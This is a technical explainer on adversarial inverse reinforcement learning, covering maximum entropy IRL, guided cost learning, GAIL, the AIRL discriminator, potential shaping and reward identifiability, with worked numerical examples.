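# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from demonstrations and weighing rewards from several sources

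## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the problem and the maximum entropy model

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a machine learning method for working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The method produces a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action. An agent that achieves a high total over time should then pursue the same ends as the demonstrator, the person or program whose behaviour is in the record (many papers say "expert"). The central difficulty for AIRL, as for other inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. AIRL also relies on a particular statistical model of how demonstrators choose. The "adversarial" part is a way of fitting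 that model when the direct calculation is too large.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′, which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the return from a run of behaviour is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect from s if it first takes action a.

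A woman walking from home to work can follow the main street straight to the office, or go to a café and continue from there along the river. If the street gives her a reward of 1, the walk to the café 0 and the river path 2, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, then the street returns 1 and the café route returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Her best policy is to go by the café, and the value of being at home is 1.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this policy from the three rewards, while IRL tries to infer the rewards from a record of the routes she takes.

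### Why look for a reward at all

The obvious alternative to inferring her reward is to copy her, by recording which action she takes in each state and training a policy to do the same. Copying requires no theory of what she wants and is enough for many purposes, but not when circumstances change. If the river path closes, a policy that copies her habits cannot predict what she will do instead, but a correctly inferred reward could.

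Economists have relied on this argument for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data give almost no basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the car tax and raising the fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut emissions. Researchers have also fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes they computed from it improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%.

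A second reason is that people often cannot write the reward down. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a competent driver, who trades off several things at once but would struggle to say how much weight to give each one. Some researchers want the reward itself, as a description of what a person or an animal wants.

For AI safety, the most important reason to infer rewards is value learning, which means learning what people want from their behaviour or judgements so that an AI system can act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that an autonomous system must align its values with people's if it is to help them without posing unwarranted risks. The paper models this as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. In route planning,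 a reward that reproduces drivers' choices on familiar roads is useful even if it is wrong about why they make them. Value learning requires getting people's reasons right when the system acts on their behalf in situations no demonstrator has faced.

### Two ambiguities

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding the reward function that a given behaviour optimises, assuming the behaviour is optimal. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by describing every reward for which a known policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the current state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison between actions, as Oh shows in the course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is therefore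 optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because all actions are then equally good. Many less trivial rewards meet it too. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for removing it, mainly preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This works poorly when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may then be no reward under which the recorded behaviour is clearly best.

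Fu and colleagues separate two ambiguities here. Many policies can explain a set of demonstrations, and many rewards can explain a policy. The first is partly a matter of limited data. If the walker went by the café on nine mornings out of ten, a policy that does so 85% of the time fits the record tolerably, and so does one at 95%. The second would survive an unlimited record. Suppose that reaching the café is worth 1.8 to her and the river path nothing. Both routes have the same returns as before, so she behaves in the same way, but now she likes the coffee and not the river. Close the river path and the two rewards disagree about what she will do. (The change that turns one reward into the other is a case of potential shaping, which never alters the best behaviour in the original environment.)

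Abbeel and Ng partly avoided the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ might list the road type and the speed limit, and θ holds the unknown weights. If the learner's expected discounted feature totals equal the demonstrator's, the learner earns the same expected discounted reward as the demonstrator whatever θ is, so it can imitate successfully without knowing the weights. But many policies produce the same totals, and matching them does not determine which policy to use.

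### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a rule for choosing. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature totals, they took the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that any other would build in preferences for which the data give no warrant. When the environment has no randomness, the solution has a simple form:

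P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

τ is a path and R(τ) is the total reward along it. Each path has weight exp(R), and the normalising constant Z is the sum of these weights over every possible path, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. For the walker, the two weights are exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(1.8) = 6.05, so Z is 8.77 and she goes by the café on 69% of mornings.

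An occasional morning on the main street no longer contradicts the theory, but is just less likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a main attraction of the approach for modelling people, who rarely behave optimally in complex tasks. However, people also make mistakes that look nothing like random slips.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on taxi drivers. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and represented the roads around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the model's most likely route covered 78.79% of the distance the driver took, and in 52.98% of trips the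 two matched for at least nine-tenths of the way. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.38% and 43.12%, and the best competing IRL method gave 77.74% and 50.75%. The model therefore predicted routes only slightly better than other IRL methods, but it had a larger advantage in assigning probabilities. The average log probability of a real route was −6.85, against −7.91 for the only competing method that gave probabilities. If these are natural logarithms, the model put nearly three times as much probability on a typical route.

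Roads are a convenient test because a turn leads where the map shows. With random dynamics, the natural extension is to multiply in the probability of each transition:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × ∏ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ))

Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how it fails in other cases, using an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A safe path always reaches a goal with a reward of 1. A shortcut reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. Without discounting, the safe path gets a weight of 2.72, the shortcut that reaches the goal gets half that, and the shortcut that ends in the bad state gets almost nothing. The formula therefore predicts that the demonstrator will take the shortcut one time in three, although its expected reward is −49.5.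 This happens because the formula treats the outcome of a gamble as something the demonstrator can partly choose.

### The causal form

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this in 2010. They maximised only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator knows at the time, and left out the randomness that the environment adds. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains the difference, the earlier version gave a bonus for the environment's own randomness, which could draw a learned policy towards unpredictable places for no other reason. The new quantity, causal entropy, is the expected discounted sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ). Maximising it under the feature-matching constraint leads to a policy that one can compute backwards from the end of the task:

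Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the usual equations for an optimal policy, except that a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard maximum over actions. The policy is a softmax, so it takes better actions exponentially more often. In the shortcut example, Q is 1 for the safe path and −49.5 for the gamble, so the demonstrator almost never gambles. For the walker, V(café) = 2 and V(home) = log(exp(1) + exp(1.8)) = 2.17, and the probability of the café route is exp(1.8 − 2.17), or 69% again. The two forms agree whenever the environment is deterministic.

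The soft value of a state is also higher when the state offers more good options. A junction with two equally good routes has a soft value log 2 higher than it would with only one, whereas a hard maximum would be the same in both cases. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the value of the state, and in this model it equals log π(a | s). AIRL relies heavily on this identity.

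The same equations can also be read as describing a demonstrator that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum entropy principle to models of very large interacting populations.

### The same model in econometrics

Econometricians had derived these equations from different assumptions in the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the walker's private reasons each morning, such as the weather or a craving for cake, add a random shock to the worth of each route. She sees the shocks and picks the route with the best total. The observer does not see them, so her choices look random, even though she does not value randomness itself. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, then her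 choice probabilities equal the softmax, and the expected worth of her best option equals the soft maximum.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves in full that the two models match. If the shocks are independent with mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus has a weight of one, the same reward gives the same Q, policy and distribution of recorded behaviour in both models. An observer therefore cannot tell from states and actions, however much data there is, whether a demonstrator was choosing at random or acting on reasons the observer missed. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, find the explanation based on missed reasons more natural, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

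An example from the econometric literature also illustrates the second ambiguity. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) always fits perfectly. For the walker, this reward is −0.37 for heading to the café, −1.17 for the street and 0 for the river path. These values reproduce her morning choices exactly but add nothing to a description of her habits. The maximum entropy principle determines which policy to infer from the data, but not which reward lies behind it.

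### Fitting the reward to the data

To fit the model, one gives the reward adjustable parameters θ and looks for the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Taking logarithms of the path formula, and dropping terms for the dynamics that do not depend on θ, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = E_demo[Σ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − log Z(θ)

The first term is easy to differentiate. For the second, the derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z. Since Z is a sum of exponentials, differentiating it brings down the gradient of each path's reward, multiplied by that path's own weight, and dividing by Z turns the weights into the model's probabilities. What comes out is an average over paths drawn from the model:

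∇L(θ) = E_demo[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_model[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)]

A step along this gradient raises the reward of what the demonstrator did and lowers the reward of what the model currently predicts. The two terms cancel when the predictions match the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer derive the same gradient for the causal form, where the soft value of the starting state replaces log Z. The soft value and log Z are equal in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state.

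Suppose the only unknown is the worth of the river path, the current guess is 2, and the walker took the café route on 90% of mornings. A reward that comes one step late is discounted by 0.9, so the demonstrated term is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. The model predicts the café route on 69% of mornings, so its term is 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. The gradient is about 0.19, so the guess should rise until the model also predicts 90%, at a worth of about 3.55.

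The reward r_θ can be a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. As Gleave and Toyer note, the original argument from entropy and feature matching then no longer applies, so the only justification is maximum likelihood, though the method still appears to work well in practice.

### The normalising constant

Z has only two terms in the walker example because there are two paths, but with ten actions and fifty steps there are 10⁵⁰ action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing paths by working backwards through the states, computing the total weight of all the paths that could follow from each one. They then worked forwards to find the expected number of visits to each state under the model. This is efficient when the states fit in a table and the transitions between them are known. Even for the Pittsburgh road network, Ziebart's group sped up training by restricting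 the sum to a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths.

Computing Z is difficult for robots because they have too many states to list and their dynamics are usually unknown. A robot described by twenty numbers, each divided into ten levels, has 10²⁰ states, and the number of operations in a single backward sweep over a general decision process grows with the square of the number of states. Computing Z amounts to solving a full reinforcement learning problem to optimality, and this has to be repeated after every adjustment to θ because the model's predictions change with the reward.

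The gradient needs only an average over the model's paths, not Z itself, but sampling those paths requires the model's softmax policy, and finding that policy is the same problem as computing Z. Fu and colleagues start from an earlier proposal to train a separate policy that generates paths, and to reweight each path by how much more or less probable it is under the model than under that policy. The reweighted average is reliable only if the generating policy stays close to the model's, so it has to keep improving as the reward changes. Adversarial training is one way to train the policy and the reward together.

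## How a classifier is trained to yield a reward

Adversarial training began as a way to generate realistic data. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) trained two models against each other. The generator produces artificial samples, and the discriminator receives a mix of real and artificial samples and estimates the probability D(x) that each sample x is real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real samples from artificial ones, and the generator better at producing samples that the discriminator misclassifies. In imitation learning, the demonstrations are the real data and the learner's policy is the generator.

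The discriminator's output has an exact meaning. Suppose that x turns up with probability p(x) in the real data and q(x) in the generator's output, and that the discriminator sees equal amounts of both. Its score at x, the average log-probability it gives to the right answer, is then proportional to

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when D = p/(p + q). Rearranging gives

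log D(x) − log(1 − D(x)) = log p(x) − log q(x)

The left-hand side is the classifier's log-odds. If q is known, adding log q to the log-odds of a well-trained classifier gives log p. In the maximum entropy model, log p is the reward of a path minus a constant, so a classifier can yield the reward up to that constant. The methods below differ in whether x is a whole path or a single step, and in whether they put the known q into the formula.

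When the generator matches the data exactly (p = q), the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input. *Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that this is the game's only optimum, assuming the discriminator is always the best possible.

### Guided cost learning

AIRL's closest ancestor did not use a classifier. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, wanted robots to learn rewards from human demonstrations when nobody has a model of the dynamics. (They write in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The obstacle was the normalising constant Z, and they estimated it from M sampled paths:

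Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces path τ. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the policy producing some paths more often than others.

The estimate is right on average for any q that covers every path, but its reliability depends heavily on q. For the walker, Z was 8.77, of which the street contributed 2.72 and the café route 6.05. If the sampling policy takes the café route 1% of the time, 99 samples in 100 give a value of 2.75 and the remaining one gives 605. The average is still 8.77, but the estimate from a batch of twenty samples will usually be 2.75. If the policy instead takes the café route 69% of the time, which is that route's probability under the model, every sample gives exactly 8.77, so one is enough. The best sampling policy is therefore the one optimal for the current reward, in the soft sense of the maximum entropy model.

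Guided cost learning trains the sampling distribution q, which earlier sampling methods had kept fixed, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. The algorithm runs the current policy, adds the new paths to a growing store, and updates the reward using the store and the demonstrations. It then improves the policy on the new reward, limiting how much the policy can change in one update, and repeats the process. It can therefore update the reward between small policy improvements, without first fully solving a reinforcement learning problem.

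With small batches, the method also had to include the demonstrations in the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise the objective could grow without limit, because the reward of a demonstrated path could keep rising without raising an estimate of Z that left out that path. With this change, the method learned neural network rewards directly from a robot's state, without hand-designed features, and a PR2 robot learned to place a dish gently in a plate rack.

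### A classifier for whole trajectories

Later the same year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is mathematically equivalent to adversarial training with a particular discriminator:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ))

This expression is p/(p + q) with the maximum entropy model in place of p and the learner's actual path probability in place of q. The second substitution is impractical in most adversarial training because, as Gleave and Toyer note, drawing samples from a generator usually takes little computation, but computing the probability of a given sample takes a lot. A policy, however, assigns a probability to every action it takes.

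The path probabilities also include the dynamics, which are unknown, but the same transition probabilities appear in the model and in q and cancel. Without discounting, the log-odds are

log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)] − log Z

In a program, this is an ordinary classifier with log q subtracted just before the final output and log Z as a trainable offset. Finn and colleagues prove that the offset that minimises the classification loss gives the same estimate of Z as guided cost learning, and that with this offset the two methods also have the same gradient for the reward.

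The learner's objective also matches that of guided cost learning, given the right loss. The original generator loss, log(1 − D), gives little signal when the discriminator can easily identify the generator's output, so practitioners often use −log D instead. Adding the two losses gives the negative of the log-odds. A policy that minimises this sum maximises the total reward plus its own entropy, as the sampling policy in guided cost learning is trained to do.

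For the walker, suppose the learner takes each route half the time and the demonstrations follow the model. The best discriminator then gives 0.383 for the street and 0.580 for the café. Adding log 0.5 to the log-odds gives −1.17 and −0.37. These differ by 0.8, as do the returns, 1 and 1.8, so the classifier has recovered the returns up to a constant, log Z.

If a policy's probabilities are known, one could also fit it to the demonstrations directly by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. Finn and colleagues give two reasons to use a discriminator anyway. First, if a policy is too simple to represent all of the demonstrated behaviour, maximum likelihood will spread its probability to cover everything, putting much of it on behaviour that falls between the demonstrated kinds and that no demonstrator shows. Adversarial training tends to produce a policy that covers fewer kinds of behaviour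 but imitates them convincingly. Second, small errors compound when a policy only copies single actions, because each mistake leads to states less like those in the demonstrations, where the next mistake is more likely.

The discriminator is optimal when exp(R)/Z equals the demonstrators' path distribution, regardless of the learner's policy. The best reward therefore stays the same while the learner changes, which Finn and colleagues expected to make training more stable. Their paper was theoretical, and they did not run the algorithm.

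Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on whole trajectories, but it learned very poorly, which they attributed to high variance. *f-IRL* (2020), a paper on a related method, gives the same explanation. The variance comes from summing the log-odds over every step. If the demonstrator's action probabilities are 10% higher than the learner's at each of 100 steps, the ratio for the whole path is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Small differences thus add up to a near-certain classification, and the output provides almost no information about how the learner could improve.

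Fu and colleagues also found that a trajectory discriminator easily overfits. Their benchmark tests used 50 demonstrations, which give a trajectory discriminator only 50 positive examples. If each demonstration lasts 100 steps, a classifier of single steps gets 5,000 positive examples. A trajectory discriminator also gives each trajectory a single score, so the learner must work out which actions were at fault.

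### GAIL: single steps without a reward

A few months before the trajectory discriminator appeared, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* whether imitation needs a reward. If the aim is to act like the demonstrator, they argued, learning a reward first is indirect and takes a lot of computation, because one must still find a policy for it afterwards.

Their argument uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state:

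ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Ho and Ermon proved that maximum entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning with the inferred reward, produces a policy with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator. In this procedure, the reward rises on steps the learner takes too rarely and falls on steps it takes too often, until the two measures agree. One can therefore try to match the measures directly.

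An exact match is the wrong target when data are limited, since the learner would have to avoid every state and action that happens to be missing from the record. Ho and Ermon instead minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The best possible score of a classifier that separates the learner's steps from the demonstrator's gives this divergence, up to a constant. Their method, GAIL, alternates between two updates. One improves a neural network D(s, a) as a classifier of single steps, and the other improves the policy, using the classifier's output as a reward. For the policy they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, so that noise in the gradient does not throw it off course. (In their paper D is the probability that a step came from the learner, the reverse of the convention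 here.)

GAIL imitated well, reaching at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance in almost every test on simulated robots. It also needs no model of the dynamics, whereas guided cost learning relied on fitted linear models being accurate. But its discriminator is an unrestricted network with no place for π in the formula, and at its best it outputs

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

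where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner. When the learner succeeds, the two are equal and D is 1/2 for every step. As a reward this is useless, because it scores all behaviour the same. Earlier in training D is informative, but only about where the current learner differs from the demonstrator. A policy trained from scratch on a discriminator saved halfway would be correcting the faults of a different learner. In GAIL, therefore, the policy is the product and the discriminator is thrown away.

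Kang rules out one workaround, which is to fit a value function Q to the finished policy and work backwards to a reward using r = Q − γE[V]. Matching occupancy measures constrains only a weighted average of the errors in the value equations. Errors in some states can cancel errors in others, so nothing guarantees that the equation holds in any particular state.

### The AIRL discriminator

Fu and colleagues combined the two designs. They classified single steps, as GAIL does, and filled in the learner's known probabilities, as the trajectory discriminator does:

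D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Only the score f is adjustable. The current policy supplies π(a | s) as a plain number. To find the log-odds, note that

1 − D(s, a) = π(a | s) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the common denominator and leaves exp f / π, so

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

An action can be common among the learner's samples just because the current policy favours it. The log π term accounts for this, so f does not have to.

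Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Collect the demonstrations.
2. Initialise the policy π and the score f, normally as neural networks with random weights.
3. Run π in the environment and record the states and actions. The method needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need an environment or a simulator to run in.
4. Train D by logistic regression to separate demonstrated steps from the learner's steps. Each demonstrated step pushes f(s, a) up in proportion to 1 − D, and each of the learner's steps pushes it down in proportion to D, so the steps that D misclassifies have the most influence.
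5. Set the learner's reward to r̂ = log D − log(1 − D).
6. Improve π on r̂ with any policy optimisation method, then return to step 3. Fu and colleagues used TRPO for simulated robots, and solved small problems exactly with tables.

(The background section of their paper prints the learner's reward with the sign reversed, but the algorithm and the appendix have it right.)

Because r̂ equals f − log π, the learner's expected total is

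E_π[Σₜ (f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ))]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus entropy. This is the same problem that a demonstrator solves in the maximum entropy model, with f as the reward. The entropy bonus follows from the form of the discriminator and doesn't need to be added separately.

Researchers still use the formula. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) starts from the same discriminator, and *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses the same cycle of sampling, classifying, estimating the reward and updating the policy.

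### One state and two actions

In one example state, the demonstrator takes the first action 80% of the time and the second 20%, while an untrained learner takes each half the time. The best discriminator gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for the first action and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for the second. The learner's rewards are the log-odds, log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916, so it should take the first action more often. Multiplying the odds by the learner's probabilities gives exp f, which is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for the first action and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the second. These are the demonstrator's action probabilities, so the score f recovers the demonstrator's policy before the learner has been updated.

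| | First action, at the start | Second action, at the start | First action, at the end | Second action, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's probability π_E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Learner's probability π | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Discriminator D | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner's reward, f − log π | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0 | 0 |
| Score f | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.223 | −1.609 |

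A perfectly trained GAIL discriminator would output the same values of D as AIRL's at both stages. The methods differ in the last row because GAIL's discriminator has no separate f, so no reward can be recovered from it once D reaches 1/2. In AIRL, f and log π cancel in the learner's reward, but f keeps its values.

The learner should move in small steps, because log π changes as the policy does, so the rewards are useful for improving the policy only near the one that produced them. If the learner treated 0.470 and −0.916 as fixed rewards and optimised them fully, it would take the first action every time. On the next round, that action's reward would be log(0.8/1) = −0.22, and the learner would shift back toward the second action.

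### The end state

In the general case, training reaches equilibrium when the learner's policy equals the demonstrator's. The discriminator then sees identical distributions and its best output is 1/2. From the formula, D = 1/2 means that exp f(s, a) = π(a | s), and since π is now π_E,

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The second equality is the maximum entropy model's identity for the advantage. The normalising constant Z also drops out, because the values of exp f over the actions in any state are probabilities and already add up to one.

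As Kang explains, the derivation assumes that the learner has matched the demonstrator and that f is flexible enough to represent the best discriminator. If training stalls early or oscillates, as adversarial training often does, f reflects the incomplete training of the learner and discriminator rather than the demonstrator.

### What changes with many states

In the one-state example f was right from the start, which is not true in general. With several states, the learner and the demonstrator also differ in where they spend their time. Write d_E(s) and d_π(s) for the share of time that each spends in state s. A step then has probability d_E(s) π_E(a | s) in the demonstrations and d_π(s) π(a | s) in the learner's samples, and the odds of the best discriminator are the ratio of the two. In AIRL the odds are also exp f / π. Setting the two equal, π cancels:

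f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s))

The second term is positive in states that the learner visits less often than the demonstrator and negative in states that the learner visits more often. It disappears entirely only when they visit every state equally often.

For the walker at equilibrium, f would be −0.37 for heading to the café, −1.17 for the street and 0 for the river path. Suppose the learner still goes by the café on only half of all mornings, while the demonstrator does so on 69%. Without discounting, 41% of the demonstrator's steps and 33% of the learner's start at the café. This difference adds 0.20 to the score of the river path and subtracts 0.12 from the score of each choice at home. The river path looks rewarding only because this learner has not taken it often enough. A new policy trained on f frozen at this point would take the café route on about 73% of mornings,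 more often than the demonstrator.

During training, the extra term does no harm and probably helps. It is the same for every action in a state, so it does not directly distort the comparison between actions, and it draws the learner towards states where the demonstrator spends time. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derives the same ratio from the learner's side. With the best discriminator, the learner's reward is log ρ_E(s, a) − log ρ_π(s, a). Maximising this reward on average minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the learner does things the demonstrator rarely does. *f-IRL* disputes this reading of AIRL, which does require the discriminator to be optimal for every policy during training.

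One can also estimate the visit ratio separately. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) trains one discriminator on states alone, whose log-odds give the visit ratio, and passes the result to a second discriminator that also takes actions as input. Removing the ratio from the second discriminator leaves the best discriminator for actions within a given state. AIRL uses one network for both estimates, so f is free of the visit ratio only once the policy matches the demonstrator. The trajectory discriminator did not have this problem because its best reward did not depend on the learner.

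### A local approximation

The move from whole paths to single steps is also inexact, although the formulas are similar. The log-odds of a path are the sum of f − log π over its steps, and AIRL uses each term as the log-odds of that step alone. Kang points out that the correct single-step classifier, derived from the trajectory model, would have to account for all the times at which the step could occur and all the histories that could lead up to it. He therefore describes the AIRL discriminator as a local surrogate, which has the right form for training but is not the exact marginal of the trajectory classifier.

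The gradient for raising the likelihood of the demonstrations depends on how often each step occurs under the reward model. AIRL's classifier approximates this frequency with exp f(s, a) multiplied by the probability that the current policy reaches s. The approximation is exact when the policy is already optimal for f. Fu and colleagues' proof that the algorithm solves the IRL problem assumes the same condition, so it applies to the end of training and does not guarantee that each earlier update raises the likelihood.

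Kang's other reservation is that the trajectory model behind the derivation is exact only in an environment without randomness. This model is the path formula under which a demonstrator took the dangerous shortcut one time in three. Kang argues that when the environment is random, one should first read f as an advantage, a score that accounts for the demonstrator's choices, and should call it a reward only after a further argument about which part of it is immediate payoff.

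That argument is necessary even when training works perfectly, because log π_E is the reward that Rawat and Rust dismissed as a mere description of habits. A policy trained from scratch on f = log π_E will reproduce the demonstrator's choices even if the environment changes. Under this reward, the soft value of every state is zero whatever the dynamics, so later consequences can't affect a choice now. If the river path closes, the score for heading to the café is still −0.37, and the new policy still goes there on 69% of mornings. Fu and colleagues observed this kind of mimicry in their experiments, so the full version of AIRL splits f into a reward part g and a shaping part h.

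## Separating the reward from the workings of the environment

In AIRL, the reward term g is meant to capture what the demonstrator gains in the current state, and the shaping term h is meant to capture whatever comes from where the environment leads next. Whether g and h can be separated depends on which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged.

### Potential shaping

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted gain in potential to the reward for each step:

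r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this change never affects which policies are optimal. Along a run that starts in s₀, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so every policy loses the same amount. They were studying reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward to speed up learning, and they traced some well-known failures of hand-made hints to bonuses that do not have this form. Conversely, they proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment.

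This is convenient for someone adding hints, but we cannot tell from behaviour in one environment whether a reward has been shaped. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with true rewards 0 and 1, and the agent can stay or switch. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| State and action | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward | Leads to, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | B |
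| A, switch | B | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 | A |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | A |
| B, switch | A | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | B |

Going to B and staying there is the best plan under both rewards. Its return from A is 9 under either reward. Its return from B is 10 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one, a difference of Φ(B).

Suppose the two actions trade effects, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. An agent with the shaped reward remains in A by choosing "switch", collecting a shaped reward of 9 per step but a true reward of zero. If it starts in B, it moves to A. With the true reward, it would go to B and remain there.

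The problem is that the reward is stored by state and action. The 9 for switching in A is 0.9 × 10 for arriving in B, and it stays in the table even after switching no longer leads to B. If the reward depended on the actual next state, it would change with the dynamics, and the shaping theorem would also apply in the new environment.

### What behaviour leaves open

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of ambiguity. Two of them are that a constant reward fits any behaviour and that rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The maximum entropy model removes both, because under it a demonstrator with a constant reward would choose at random, and one with a doubled reward would choose more consistently.

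The remaining ambiguity is exactly potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state, there is one reward that makes π optimal in the soft sense and v its value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

This equation rearranges the identity log π = Q − V. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one value per state. Setting v to zero gives r = log π again.

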